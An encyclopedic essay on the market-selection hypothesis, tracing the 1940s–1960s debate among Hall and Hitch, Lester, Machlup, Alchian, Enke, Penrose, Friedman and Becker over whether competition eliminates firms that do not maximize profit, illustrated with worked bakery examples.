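# The market-selection hypothesis: whether competition eliminates firms that do not maximize profit

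## The 1940s dispute over whether firms maximize profit

The market-selection hypothesis is the claim that competition removes firms that do not behave as profit maximizers would. A profit maximizer chooses the most profitable option open to it. The American economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman gave the idea its best-known form in the early 1950s. They used it to justify treating firms as profit maximizers when predicting prices or employment, without first finding out what their managers think or want. The hypothesis also matters to anyone who wants a firm to serve some purpose besides profit, because if it is true, such a firm should not last.

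The market-selection hypothesis grew out of what economists call the marginalist controversy. Mongin's *The Marginalist Controversy* (1997) dates the main dispute to 1946–1953, when the *American Economic Review* published a series of papers for and against the standard theory of the firm, and traces the wider argument back to 1939.

### Profit and the marginal rule

Profit is a firm's revenue minus its costs, but economists count more costs than accountants do. Suppose an owner has put 100 into a bakery and could earn 6 a year on the same money elsewhere. She will eventually leave unless the bakery yields at least 6 a year, so economists count that 6 as a cost. They call it normal profit, the return just high enough to keep capital and owners in an industry. A firm with "zero profit" in an economics text is therefore still earning this normal return. If the bakery yields only 4, its accountant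 will report a profit of 4 and an economist a loss of 2.

Under the marginal rule, a firm decides how much to produce by comparing what the next unit adds to revenue with what it adds to cost. Suppose the bakery is too small to influence the market price, which is 10 a batch, and successive batches cost 6, 8, 10 and 12. The first batch adds 4 to profit, the second adds 2, the third adds nothing and the fourth would lose 2, so the bakery makes three batches. (It would earn the same by stopping at two, but by convention a firm keeps producing as long as each unit covers its cost.) If wages rise so that every batch costs 2 more, the costs become 8, 10, 12 and 14, and the bakery makes only two batches. This reasoning leads to the textbook prediction that firms produce less and employ fewer people when labour costs more.

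The owner's 6 is the same whether she bakes one batch or four, so it doesn't affect her choice of output, but it does determine whether she stays in business. Two or three batches leave exactly the 6 she needs, while one or four leave only 4. So when the best available choice brings in only normal profit, a markedly worse one brings a loss.

A firm large enough to affect the price must also calculate how much revenue an extra unit adds. If it can sell two units at 10 each but three only at 9 each, the third unit adds 27 minus 20, or 7, to its revenue. The firm should compare this marginal revenue with the unit's cost. To calculate marginal revenue, it must know how strongly buyers react to price, which economists express as the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one per cent.

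### The surveys by Hall and Hitch and by Lester

In 1939, the Oxford economists Robert Hall and Charles Hitch published evidence that businessmen do not maximize profit. They and their colleagues had questioned 38 businessmen. According to Kishore (2020), in *Theory of Full-Cost or Average Cost Pricing*, these were 33 manufacturers, three retailers and two builders. Most were vague about elasticity, and many made no attempt to estimate it. A high proportion set their prices by what Hall and Hitch called "full cost", estimating the average cost per unit at some "normal" level of output, including overheads, and adding a percentage for profit.

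The bakery example shows how full-cost pricing differs from the marginal rule. If the bakery normally makes three batches, ingredients and labour cost 24 and the owner's normal profit is 6, so the full-cost price is 30 divided by three, or 10 per batch. If customers leave, the price stays at 10 because the calculation does not include demand. Hall and Hitch concluded that such a rule of thumb could maximize profit only by accident.

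Hall and Hitch's evidence did not fully support their conclusion. Mongin calls their sample unrepresentative, and the firms' answers were not uniform. Heflebower's (1955) review of the whole debate, *Full Costs, Cost Changes, and Prices*, notes that a few firms in their report admitted they might charge more than full cost when demand was exceptionally high, and that a larger number might charge less in a deep slump. Demand could therefore affect prices, at least at the extremes. Hall and Hitch also explained rigid prices in a way that is hard to reconcile with their own findings. They reasoned that a seller with a few rivals expects them to match a price cut but ignore a price rise. Cutting the price would then win few customers and raising it would lose many, so the safest course is to leave it alone. Mongin points out that this argument needs a firm that maximizes profit and knows something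 about its demand, which Hall and Hitch had denied.

The finding has held up, though, as a description of what firms report. Altomonte (2015) presented survey answers from more than 14,000 European firms. Among those that set their own prices, roughly 75 per cent reported a mark-up on total cost and 25 per cent a mark-up on variable or marginal cost.

Richard Lester, an American economist, came at the theory from the side of wages. Around 1940 a minimum wage took effect in the southern United States and raised Southern labour costs relative to Northern ones. By the reasoning in the bakery example, Southern employment should have suffered. In some of the industries concerned it grew faster than in the North. Lester sent companies a questionnaire about how they responded when their relative costs went up, and in 1946 he published the answers, which Mongin lists from most to least frequent:

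1. make production more efficient;
2. introduce labour-saving equipment;
3. put more effort into selling;
4. change the price or quality of the product;
5. cut output and employment.

The response that should come first under the simple theory ranked last. The top-ranked response, becoming more efficient, also troubled Lester, because a firm that can do so after its wage bill rises could presumably have done so before, and had been forgoing profit. He thought his results cast doubt on marginal theory as a whole. The employment figures alone don't quite support that conclusion, since two regions may grow at different rates for reasons unrelated to wages, but the questionnaire answers also counted against the theory.

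### Machlup's reply

Fritz Machlup answered both surveys later in 1946. He began with the method. Questionnaires, he argued, draw unrepresentative samples, allow manipulation that nobody notices, and yield answers whose wording can mean several things. (Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, was ruder, and likened the procedure to asking octogenarians how they account for their long lives.)

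Machlup then argued that the findings, even taken at face value, told only against the simplest textbook model, in which a firm adjusts at once in a market of many small sellers. Other models from the same family could accommodate them. Full-cost pricing might be a device by which a handful of sellers keep their prices in line with one another. Or the customary mark-up might record what a firm has learned about its buyers. A formula associated with the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson makes the second possibility exact. For a firm that maximizes profit,

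(P − MC) / P = 1 / e

where P is the price, MC the marginal cost and e the elasticity of demand. With a marginal cost of 8 and a price of 10 the margin is one fifth of the price, which is the best margin if e equals 5. A businessman who has never heard of elasticity could arrive at it by habit, provided he trims the margin when his customers become more sensitive to price.

That proviso can be tested, but hardly anyone tested it. Heflebower gathered evidence that margins did move roughly with the business cycle, and counted this as support for the standard theory. Mongin complains that Heflebower did not make even a rough attempt to check the formula against the numbers. The complaint seems fair. If defenders of the theory may choose whichever model fits the latest survey, their defence is hard to refute, so its survival is little evidence that it is right.

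The best-remembered part of the reply is an analogy that Machlup restated twenty years later in *Theories of the Firm* (1967). In theory, a driver who wants to overtake a truck must estimate the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them and how fast he can accelerate. A real driver sizes up the situation and goes. A theory that assumes the driver calculates can still predict that fog will slow traffic, provided there are many cars on the road, but it cannot predict how fast Mr. X will drive. Machlup held that the theory of the firm likewise exists to predict, for example, how the price of cotton textiles will change when wages rise, not what a particular corporation will charge. He saw the "firm" in the theory as only a link in the reasoning from cause to effect.

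This answers the objection that managers do not perform the calculations. It is a much weaker answer to Lester, who complained partly that employment had not moved in the predicted direction. Mongin likewise argues that the surveys in general were about the very kind of prediction by which Machlup wanted the theory judged.

Most American economists considered the matter closed after a 1953 conference where Heflebower presented his review. Machlup was more cautious. In 1967 he called the outcome a draw, saying that the marginal theory was secure in the textbooks while its rivals were active in the journals, chiefly in work on industries with few firms. He also conceded that "many, very many, firms" do not face vigorous competition, and that their managers have room to pursue goals other than profit.

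### From the dispute to the selection argument

In 1967 Machlup gave a reason to trust the theory of profit maximization where competition is vigorous, and it did not depend on his driver analogy. New firms enter any industry that pays more than normal profit until it no longer does. After that, any firm that earns less than the maximum makes a loss. He quoted the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who had written in 1928 that competing producers must charge the competitive price "under penalty of economic death". Machlup acknowledged a weakness in this argument. He defined effective competition as competition that presses profits down to the tolerable minimum, so his definition already contains the result.

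The bare selection argument can do without the definition. It is a chain with four links:

1. Firms differ in ways that affect their profit.
2. The differences last.
3. Profit decides who grows.
4. The firms that earn less shrink or close.

If two bakeries each start with a capital of 100 and reinvest all their profit, and one earns 10 per cent a year and the other 5, they will have about 673 and 265 after twenty years. Even if neither baker intends or notices it, the more profitable bakery's share of their combined capital will rise from half to 72 per cent after twenty years and 91 per cent after fifty.

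The argument needs every link. If the two bakeries swap rates of return every year, so that the differences do not last, they are level again at the end of every second year. If the better baker spends half her profit on herself, both businesses grow at 5 per cent and their shares never change. The last link depends on the owner's alternatives. An owner who could get 6 per cent elsewhere will eventually close the slower bakery, while one who is content with 5 may keep it open for life. Whether real industries have all four links is an empirical question, but economists have often assumed that they do. Foss and Klein (2005), in *The Theory of the Firm and Its Critics*, note that theorists explain why firms are organized as they are by "asserting (but not demonstrating)" that the observed arrangements are efficient, for instance because selection has sorted the firms.

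Even if every link holds, selection can favour profit maximizers, in the sense that their share grows, without the whole market behaving as if every firm were a maximizer. Writers often confuse the first claim with the second, the as-if claim. In the twenty-year example, selection favours the better bakery throughout, yet the worse one still holds more than a quarter of the capital. The winner also need not be a maximizer, because selection works only on the firms that exist. A bakery earning 10 per cent might have earned 15 if someone cleverer had run it.

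The as-if claim can also be true, or nearly true, when selection has eliminated no firms. Machlup imagines a tariff that shuts out foreign goods. Domestic profits rise, and managers respond by spending more time on coffee breaks, cocktail parties and golf. He argues that output still rises, only somewhat less than it would under keener managers. The market moves in the direction the theory predicts, although no firm has closed and no manager has maximized profit. A correct prediction about the direction of prices is therefore weak evidence that competition has eliminated any firms.

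Selection in the strict sense happens when poor performers close or lose ground to faster-growing rivals. An industry can also change by adaptation, when existing firms alter what they do. If four out of ten bakeries have wasteful ovens, the waste disappears whether those four go bankrupt or buy new ovens. Average cost in the trade may look the same either way, but the owners keep their firms only if they adapt. Lester's companies were adapting when they responded to higher wages by looking for efficiencies, and his results are arguably better evidence of competitive pressure than he or Machlup recognized.

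Customers, creditors and rivals respond to what a firm does, not to its motives, and its profit depends on their responses. A baker who wants the largest possible profit may misjudge her customers every week, while another who cares mostly about the quality of her bread may follow her father's pricing rule and happen to charge the profit-maximizing price. Machlup noticed that when conditions change, the reaction that maximizes profit is usually also the one that serves survival, so an observer cannot tell from the reaction which aim the manager had in mind. Hall, Hitch and Lester had mostly asked managers how they decided, and Machlup had spent much of his reply on what the answers meant. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, recounts that Alchian later dismissed both Lester's and Machlup's positions as irrelevant.

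## Alchian's 1950 argument and the first replies

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian argued that it matters little whether managers do marginal calculations, because firms survive or fail according to their results. He began with the problem that anyone who tries to maximize profit usually cannot know which action will do so.

### Why "maximize profit" does not tell a firm what to do

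According to Levallois, Alchian had run into this problem while working at the RAND Corporation, which grew out of a postwar US Air Force project to study military questions. His first study there concerned learning curves, which engineers used to predict the labour needed for the next aircraft of a type from the number the factory had already built. Alchian tested the curves on 22 types of wartime fighter and bomber, and the predictions for a run of 1,000 aircraft were off by 25 per cent on average. Nobody could say which of two designs would turn out cheaper if their predicted costs differed by a tenth. Charles Hitch, who had questioned businessmen in Oxford, headed RAND's economists and encouraged the study.

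RAND also struggled with what its economists called the criteria problem. In January 1950 it presented the Air Force with a large comparison of bombing systems, based mainly on cost per unit of damage. The critics, nearly all former aircrew, objected that the comparison gave human lives no more weight than machinery. Better cost estimates would not have satisfied them, because they disagreed with RAND about what to count.

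The 1950 paper states both difficulties in general form. Each action open to a firm has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges overlap. Suppose the baker can keep her shop as it is, for a profit of 5 or 7 with equal odds, or open a second shop, for a profit of 20 or a loss of 4. Opening the second shop is more profitable only if trade is good. The rule "choose the most profitable action" gives her no guidance, because she must choose before she knows how trade will turn out.

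The baker could go by the average, which is 6 for the old arrangement and 8 for the second shop. Alchian rejected this because an average ignores the spread of possible results, which is what uncertainty adds. A baker with debts might sensibly prefer the safer 6. He allowed that "maximum profit" makes sense after the event, when someone can see which choice would have earned the most. As a rule for choosing beforehand, it works only if the worst result of one action beats the best result of every other. He credited the point to the economist Gerhard Tintner.

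Alchian called the rule of choosing the highest average profit meaningless, which goes a little far, since the rule is a definite instruction. But nothing in the concept of profit makes this rule better than other ways of weighing gains against risks, and a manager who doesn't follow it has not misunderstood profit.

### Selection on realized profit

Alchian avoided the difficulty by looking at firms' results instead of their decisions. In his account, firms that realize positive profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning or accident produced the profit. A firm also has to beat only its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner in a race wins even if all the runners are loafing.

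To see what selection could do alone, Alchian first imagined firms without foresight or motive. He compared them to thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict that all the traffic will soon be there, because everyone else will have run out of petrol. The travellers still moving will look wise, though they were only lucky. If the petrol supplies then move to another road, some of the people stranded there can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed course. Alchian wrote that survivors may seem to have adapted to the environment when "the environment has adopted them".

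The example works only if somebody happens to be on the right road. Alchian expected variety to ensure this. He noted that if enough people bet at random at a racecourse, someone will pick the winner of all eight races. But with eight horses in each race, a random bettor does this about once in 17 million attempts, and no industry has that many firms. If the best way of running a bakery is equally unlikely to be found by chance, no baker will have found it, and selection will favour the best of the methods bakers are using.

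### Borel's coin-tossers and the evidence of long survival

Alchian argued that firms can last for generations through luck rather than skill. He illustrated this with a game from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses his lead. Alchian reported that on average a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so after a thousand.

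The standard approximation for such a game makes it possible to check him. The chance that a pair has not yet drawn level is about

1 / √(πn)

where n is half the number of tosses. An eight-hour day has 28,800 tosses and ten years of such days have about 105 million, so n is about 52.6 million and the chance is about 1 in 12,850. Of a million pairs, 78 should remain. Over a thousand years n is a hundred times larger and the chance ten times smaller, which leaves 8 pairs. Alchian's figures are somewhat high, but some pairs do play on for a thousand years by luck alone.

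The winner of the first toss is like a firm that has one coin in reserve, gains or loses one coin at a time, and closes when the reserve is gone. Alchian argued that one can conclude nothing from a business's having lasted a hundred years without knowing how many firms started, and how large, risky and frequent their gambles were. Survival in the formula depends heavily on how often firms bet. If they make one such bet a second, about 25 in a million last a century. If they make one a year, n is 50 and about 8 per cent last, so a town that began with 1,000 of them would have about 80 century-old firms, none of them better run than those that failed.

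The age of the survivors can also mislead. Half of all pairs stop at the second toss, but nearly a third of the pairs that last ten years go on to last a hundred. Someone who saw failure become rarer with age might conclude that the old players had learned something, when they had only built up a large lead by chance. Better evidence of skill would be, for example, a practice that predicts which of several similar young firms will last. Alchian thought one might argue that the real world has too few old firms for a theory of pure chance, though he offered no count.

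### Imitation, innovation and trial and error

Alchian first showed what selection could do if businessmen acted without purpose. He didn't believe that they act at random, though, so he then assumed that they pursue positive profit, but not maximum profit.

Managers who cannot calculate the best action copy whatever seems to have worked for others. Alchian thought customary mark-ups, standard accounting ratios and "proper" advertising budgets came from this copying. On this view, the full-cost pricing that Hall and Hitch had found is a habit that firms copied from successful ones. Copying also protects the manager, who is unlikely to be blamed for doing what everyone does.

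He doubted, though, that a firm can follow full-cost pricing. The bakery's full-cost price was 10 a batch, assuming it sells three. If customers buy only one, the baker takes in 10, which is less than her full cost of 12 (6 for ingredients and labour and 6 for her normal profit). Alchian compared the rule to controlling a car's speed by moving the speedometer needle by hand.

Some people innovate on purpose, and others do so by copying badly. A baker might misread a rival's recipe and produce a better loaf, which other bakers then copy. Alchian remarked that people who depart from custom are called innovators if they succeed and reckless if they fail.

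Alchian argued that a firm that makes small changes and keeps those that raise profit will reach its best position only if profit rises all the way there. Economists had often supposed that a firm could find its best position by this kind of trial and error. Alchian compared such a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. By always crawling upward, the grasshopper can reach the top of the rock it is on, but to reach the top of the mound it might have to go down for a while or hop to another rock.

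They also need a stable background. Suppose the baker raises her price and her profit goes up by 3 in the month when a rival across the street closes. She cannot tell whether the new price helped or hurt. She can observe only whether she still makes enough to carry on, and Alchian concluded that in a changing environment trial and error "becomes survival or death". An industry may still discover what works, because many firms try many things at once and some succeed.

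Alchian called the evidence overwhelmingly unfavourable to trial and error but cited none, and his argument does not apply equally to every firm. A chain with forty similar shops can try two prices in the same month, each in half the shops. If a rival closes that month, both halves are affected about equally, so the chain can still compare the prices. It may still miss the best price, since it compares only the prices it thinks of trying.

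### What an economist can still predict

Lester had asked companies what they did when wages rose, and few said they cut employment. Alchian considered the extreme case in which every businessman says he does not adjust his labour force at all, and argued that the standard prediction about labour could still hold.

Suppose half the firms in an industry use 6 hours of labour and 4 worth of machinery to make each unit, and the other half use 4 hours and 6 worth of machinery. At a wage of 1 an hour, both kinds of firm have costs of 10 a unit. If the wage rises to 1.25, the cost rises to 11.5 for the labour-heavy firms and 11 for the others. If the price then settles at 11, the labour-heavy firms lose 0.5 on every unit until they close, and the industry's average falls from 5 hours a unit to 4, even though every manager could have truthfully told Lester that he had changed nothing.

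Alchian concluded that questionnaires cannot test the theory, and he seems to be right about that. But he did not address Lester's employment figures, which covered whole industries and did not depend on what managers said. His prediction also requires that firms differ. If all of them had used 6 hours, the higher wage might have closed some, but the rest would still have used 6.

Like Machlup's forecast of traffic in fog, this prediction is about the whole population of firms, not any single one. Levallois argues that the logic is statistical first and biological second. Alchian had learned statistics at Stanford from W. Allen Wallis, who taught the methods of Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who had also recast Darwin's theory in statistical terms. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without knowing where any molecule will go next, and as Levallois reads him, Alchian treated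 businessmen as the molecules. Alchian said in a footnote that the similarity to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that makes such predictions, was no coincidence. The comparison suits an industry of thousands of firms better than one of five, where one owner's unusual choices can shift the average.

Alchian also distinguished the chance that a firm tries a method from the chance that it survives after trying it. Suppose 100 firms adopt a method with which three in ten survive, and 10 firms adopt a better one with which nine in ten survive. Afterwards, 30 firms use the worse method and 9 use the better one, so an economist who assumed that the most common practice among survivors was the best would be wrong. If conditions and survival rates stayed the same, more firms would be using the better method than the worse one after the third round, but Alchian did not expect conditions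 to stay the same.

### From positive profit to maximum profit

This is a much weaker claim than that only profit maximizers survive. Alchian warned that the requirement of positive profit was weaker than that of maximum profit, "with which, unfortunately, it has been confused". He added that economists may be going too far if they argue that firms converge on what they would have chosen with perfect foresight. He held that confidence in the predicted effects of a tax or a minimum wage should depend on how close firms were to the best arrangement before the change. He also thought economists did not need to assume that each firm acts as if it knew their diagrams.

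Later writers have nonetheless credited Alchian with more. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, attribute to Alchian, Enke and Friedman the same intuition, that capital movements will eventually drive out firms that do not maximize profits. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, credit him with showing that economists can model firms as if they behave rationally. Levallois also reads Alchian as expecting that only maximizing firms will remain in an industry, by analogy with Fisher's theorem that natural selection uses up the differences in fitness within a population.

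The paper partly invites this reading. Alchian wrote that survival may push firms toward an "unknowable optimum", and he assured economists that they could keep their usual tools. But he did not claim that firms reach the optimum.

Alchian first made his argument in class, thought it too obvious to publish, and wrote it up only because his colleague Stephen Enke urged him to. In 1951 Enke added the assumption of intense competition. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote him as saying that in the long run, where firms compete actively, only those that have "almost or completely" optimized their position, by luck or by skill, survive. On this view, economists can predict "as if each and every firm knew how to secure maximum long-run profits".

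The bakery shows why competition makes the difference. With the same batch costs as before (6, 8, 10 and 12) and the same normal profit of 6, what the owner has left before counting that 6 depends on the price and on how many batches she makes:

| Price per batch | 1 batch | 2 batches | 3 batches | 4 batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 11 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

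At a price of 12 all of these bakeries survive, including the one that makes a single batch and earns half of what it could. The high earnings attract new bakeries, and the price falls. At 11 the one-batch bakery fails. At 10 only the bakeries that make the profit-maximizing two or three batches are left. A bakery must then maximize profit to avoid a loss, whether or not the baker knows it.

Alchian had rejected this step a year earlier. He wrote that claiming the two are the same under perfect competition hides an important difference behind "a very implausible assumption". Enke, however, stated his assumption openly, and he excluded isolated monopolies.

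Enke's conclusion needs intense competition and also at least a few firms that have hit on the best output and can expand or attract imitators, because selection works only on the firms that exist. Suppose every baker, old or new, makes four batches because that is the custom. New bakeries stop arriving when the price reaches 10.5, at which four batches bring in 42, cost 36 and leave exactly 6. A baker who made three would have 7.5 left, but no one does, so the whole trade goes on overproducing without losses.

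### Penrose's objections and Alchian's answer

The economist Edith Penrose attacked from another side in 1952. She had been Machlup's student at Johns Hopkins, according to Liberty Matters (2017), an online forum, and she wrote against biological analogies in the theory of the firm generally. Two of her targets came from the economist Kenneth Boulding and the other was Alchian's natural selection. Alchian had matched heredity with imitation, mutation with innovation and natural selection with positive profits. (He did not say what inside a firm keeps its behaviour steady from year to year, a gap that Winter later took up.)

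Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?* sets out Penrose's objection to Alchian's argument. Penrose accepted analogies that merely brighten a dull explanation, but she held that an analogy can explain something only if the two things compared work alike in the respects that matter. She thought that Alchian's conclusions rested on an analogy between firms and organisms, and that the two do not work alike because people in firms have intentions. She argued that calling an innovation a chance mutation leaves it unexplained, whereas it is easy to understand as somebody's attempt to do something.

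She also objected on political grounds, a part of her paper that Levallois complains commentators have ignored. She warned that the language of natural law gives the growth of firms an "aura of naturalness" and draws attention away from ethics and public policy. In a footnote she quoted the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, for whom the growth of a large business was "merely a survival of the fittest". Levallois connects her wariness of such language with her opposition to McCarthyism, though he admits that he has no direct evidence that politics dictated her view. Late in life she told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised that view. Her point is a fair warning about how people use the argument, but it applies less to Alchian's own version, in which the survivors may be mediocre firms lucky enough to face worse rivals.

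Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on the biological comparison, which he had added because readers of an earlier draft found it helpful. The Chicago and Paris examples support this, since neither needs heredity or mutation. But his 1950 paper called imitation, innovation and positive profits the economic counterparts of the biological terms, so the comparison was more than decorative.

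*Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing* (Garcia Gojon 2023), a student conference paper, summarizes the next part of the exchange, on prediction and competition. Penrose argued that if economists knew which firms would survive, they would also know how to make a profit. Alchian answered that knowing the conditions for survival differs from knowing how to meet them in a particular case. The wage example supports him, because an economist can know that higher wages favour firms that use less labour and still not know how to run a factory.

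Penrose's rejoinder, also in 1953, was harder to answer. She said that Alchian's results match those of the standard theory only if competition is intense, and that a model of random action gives no reason to expect intense competition. In the bakery trade, the price fell from 12 to 10 because high earnings attracted newcomers. If people opened bakeries at random, no more of them would enter at a price of 12 than at 10. This objection is more serious for Enke, whose conclusion depends on that fall in price, than for Alchian, who needed only that firms with losses close. Alchian could explain the newcomers with the later pages of his own paper, where people do pursue profit, but then their motives would explain part of what he had attributed to selection.

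## Friedman's 1953 defence of the profit-maximizing assumption

Alchian used selection to show how much economists could predict without assuming that firms maximize profit. Three years later, in a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman used selection to defend the assumption itself. The surveys seemed to have refuted the assumption, since few businessmen described anything like the marginal rule. Friedman answered that managers' accounts of their own decisions are the wrong evidence, and that competition gives economists a reason to trust the assumption.

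### Why Friedman set the surveys aside

Friedman held that the only relevant test of a theory is whether its predictions agree with experience. His first example was the formula for a body falling in a vacuum. At an air pressure of about 15 pounds per square inch, the formula is very nearly right for a compact ball dropped from a roof but badly wrong for a feather. Comparing that pressure with the zero pressure of a vacuum therefore cannot show whether the formula will work. Friedman added that a statement of where the formula works is "an essential part of the hypothesis".

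By this standard, most of the marginalist controversy had missed the point. Participants argued over whether businessmen consult schedules of marginal cost and revenue, and largely neglected whether prices and employment move as the theory predicts. Friedman noted one exception, which was that Lester had cited employment figures, from American minimum-wage changes and from a German employment scheme called the Papen plan, that seemed to contradict the theory. Of the other papers Friedman listed, only a brief comment by the economist George Stigler mentioned these figures.

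### The leaves and the billiard player

Friedman then proposed that the leaves on a tree are positioned as if each one sought as much sunlight as its neighbours left available, knew the physics of light and could move at will. This hypothesis correctly predicts that leaves are generally denser on the south side of a tree, though less so where something shades that side. Leaves cannot do any of these things, but sunlight helps them grow, so more leaves survive where there is more sunlight.

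His other example was an expert billiard player. Someone could predict his shots very well by supposing that he works out the best angles from mathematical formulas. He doesn't, but a player who could not get roughly the same results would not be an expert. If asked for his method, he may say that he just figures it out, and then rub a rabbit's foot for luck. Friedman thought this answer was about as helpful as a businessman's statement that he sets prices by average cost.

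Both examples explain why a pattern can look calculated when nobody has calculated it, but they give less support to the idea that the result is the best possible. An expert billiard player only has to be better than most other players, and he will still miss some shots. If the best player in town makes seven shots out of ten, the formulas correctly predict where he aims but overstate how often he succeeds.

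### The selection passage

Friedman wrote that it is "only a short step" from these examples to the hypothesis that, under a wide range of circumstances, individual firms behave as if they were rationally seeking the highest expected returns and knew their costs and the demand for their products.

He then argued from selection that, whether habit, chance or something else determines a firm's behaviour, the firm prospers and gains resources with which to expand when it acts as an informed maximizer would, and otherwise tends to lose resources. He concluded that economists can accept the assumption of maximization largely because it "summarizes appropriately the conditions for survival".

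In a footnote, Friedman said that his example of the leaves was independent of Alchian's paper but much in the same spirit. In Alchian's account, though, firms survive if they have realized a positive profit, by whatever means, while Friedman's wording allows only firms whose behaviour coincides with maximization to survive, not those that merely do fairly well.

At a price of 12, the owner of the earlier single-batch bakery earns exactly the 6 she needs, so she survives by Alchian's criterion. According to Friedman's passage she should be losing resources, but she is holding steady. The two criteria give the same result only once the price has fallen far enough to put her out of business. Friedman's stronger claim therefore needs intense competition, which Enke had stated as a condition in 1951 but Friedman does not mention in the passage.

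Friedman also set aside the problem Alchian had started from, which is that nobody can deliberately maximize profit in advance because outcomes are uncertain. He agreed with this and so wrote of "expected returns", a term he used broadly enough to cover both a person who chooses the highest average receipts and one who also weighs the risk. By that definition, the baker may be maximizing her expected returns whether she chooses the safe 6 or the gamble averaging 8. Her creditors will look only at the money that comes in, so selection cannot be relied on to favour every choice that the definition counts as maximizing. Friedman said these issues were not basic to his argument about method and did not pursue them.

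### The exception for outside resources

Friedman allowed one exception. He wrote that a business that does not behave like a maximizer "can be kept in existence only by the addition of resources from outside". He did not develop the remark, but it matters to anyone who wants a firm to serve a purpose other than maximizing profit, because it implies that such a firm could last with outside support.

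Suppose a bakery gives away so much bread that it loses 3 a year in cash. It will use up its savings and close unless someone covers the loss. A donor could do so by paying 3 a year, or by making a single gift of 50, which yields 3 a year for ever if the bakery invests it at 6 per cent. A parent company with profits from another trade, a government or a forgiving lender could also keep it open.

It is less clear whether the exception covers an owner who accepts a low return. A bakery that yields 4 to an owner who could earn 6 elsewhere needs no outside cash, because she accepts the lower return. If the 2 she gives up counts as a resource from outside, the exception includes every owner who cares enough about something else to give up some income. Otherwise, Friedman was wrong to write "only", because her bakery can survive without any addition of resources.

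The cost of the exception depends on how strong competition is. The one-batch bakery needs no help at a price of 12, 1 a year at a price of 11, and 2 a year at a price of 10. The owner does the same thing in each case.

Friedman presumably thought that few outsiders would fund a firm that does not maximize profit. Lenders and investors who want a good return will avoid a firm that wastes money, but only if they are good judges of profit. Blume and Easley give examples in which investors with mistaken expectations keep non-maximizing firms in business. An economist who relies on investors to discipline firms therefore also needs a reason to believe that competition corrects or removes investors who misjudge profit.

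### Becker's firms that choose at random

Gary Becker, also a Chicago economist, went further in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), arguing that economists' main predictions about markets would hold even if buyers and firms chose at random.

The argument is simplest for buyers. Suppose someone has 20 to spend on onions and other food, and divides it at random, with every division equally likely. On average he spends 10 on onions, which buys ten of them at a price of 1 and five at a price of 2. He buys fewer on average when the price rises because his money doesn't go as far, even though he chooses at random.

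Firms can borrow and grow, so Becker did not give them a fixed budget. He relied on the fact that they cannot make losses for ever. The higher the price of their product, the more methods and scales of production are profitable.

A rise in the price of an input works the same way. Suppose bakers can make a batch of bread by any of five methods, which use different amounts of labour and gas. Labour costs 1 per unit throughout, a batch sells for 12, and the costs below include normal profit.

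| Method | Labour | Gas | Cost when gas is 1 | Cost when gas is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 11 | 11.5 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 10 | 11 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 9 | 11.5 |
| D | 3 | 7 | 10 | 13.5 |
| E | 2 | 10 | 12 | 17 |

At first every method covers its cost. If bakers choose at random, a fifth of them use each method, and the average batch takes 5 units of gas. Then the price of gas rises to 1.5. Bakers using D lose 1.5 on every batch and those using E lose 5. They can carry on for a while, but eventually they must close or try another method. Once only A, B and C are left in equal numbers, the average batch takes about 2.7 units of gas. Bakers who maximized profit would also have used less gas, but their use would have fallen from 5 to 2, as they switched from C to B.

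Alchian's similar argument about wages requires firms that already use different methods. Becker's bakers can all start with method E, since those who lose money may draw again. But his result also depends on the price of bread. If so many bakers close that a batch sells for 13.5, method D pays again and average gas use rises to 3.75. If the price reached 17, all five methods would pay, and a batch would take as much gas as before, though customers would presumably buy less bread.

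### How much the random firm proves

In the textbook theory, the prediction about supply holds for each firm separately. Suppose a baker sells q₁ batches at price p₁ and q₂ at price p₂, while her input prices stay the same. If she maximizes profit, then at p₁ she must do at least as well with q₁ as she would have done with q₂, and at p₂ the reverse is true. Adding the two conditions cancels her costs and leaves

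(p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂) ≥ 0

so she never sells less when the price is higher. Economists call the underlying condition, that no choice made at other prices would have earned more at the current ones, the weak axiom of profit maximization. Dasgupta (2009), in *Supply Theory*, notes that empirical studies seem to find violations of it frequently, and presents Becker's paper as a well-known response to such evidence. Becker could accept the violations because he needed only the average to move the right way.

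A higher price does not always raise a firm's average output. Take the earlier bakery, whose batches cost 6, 8, 10 and 12 and whose owner needs 6 beyond those costs, and suppose it can bake at most four batches. At a price of 10 she can make two or three batches without a loss, so a baker choosing at random makes 2.5 on average. At a price of 12 she can make anything from one to four, and the average is still 2.5 because the higher price allows both smaller and larger outputs. Supply then rises only if the higher price keeps more bakeries in business.

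*Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois, 2009) recounts the economist Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker had not removed rationality from his argument about buyers, because he still assumed that consumers take prices as given. The objection also applies to the bakers, who respond to a gas price of 1.5 and a bread price of 12 that somebody else has set. Becker's argument explains how random choosers respond to a price change, but not how prices come to change. Penrose had found the same gap in Alchian's account of random entry.

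The statistician Cosma Shalizi raises a different problem in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018). Becker meant to defend the Chicago approach, but if predictions about markets hold however people decide, economists do not need to assume that people maximize. Shalizi writes that keeping an assumption because it is superfluous "is a very strange rule of method".

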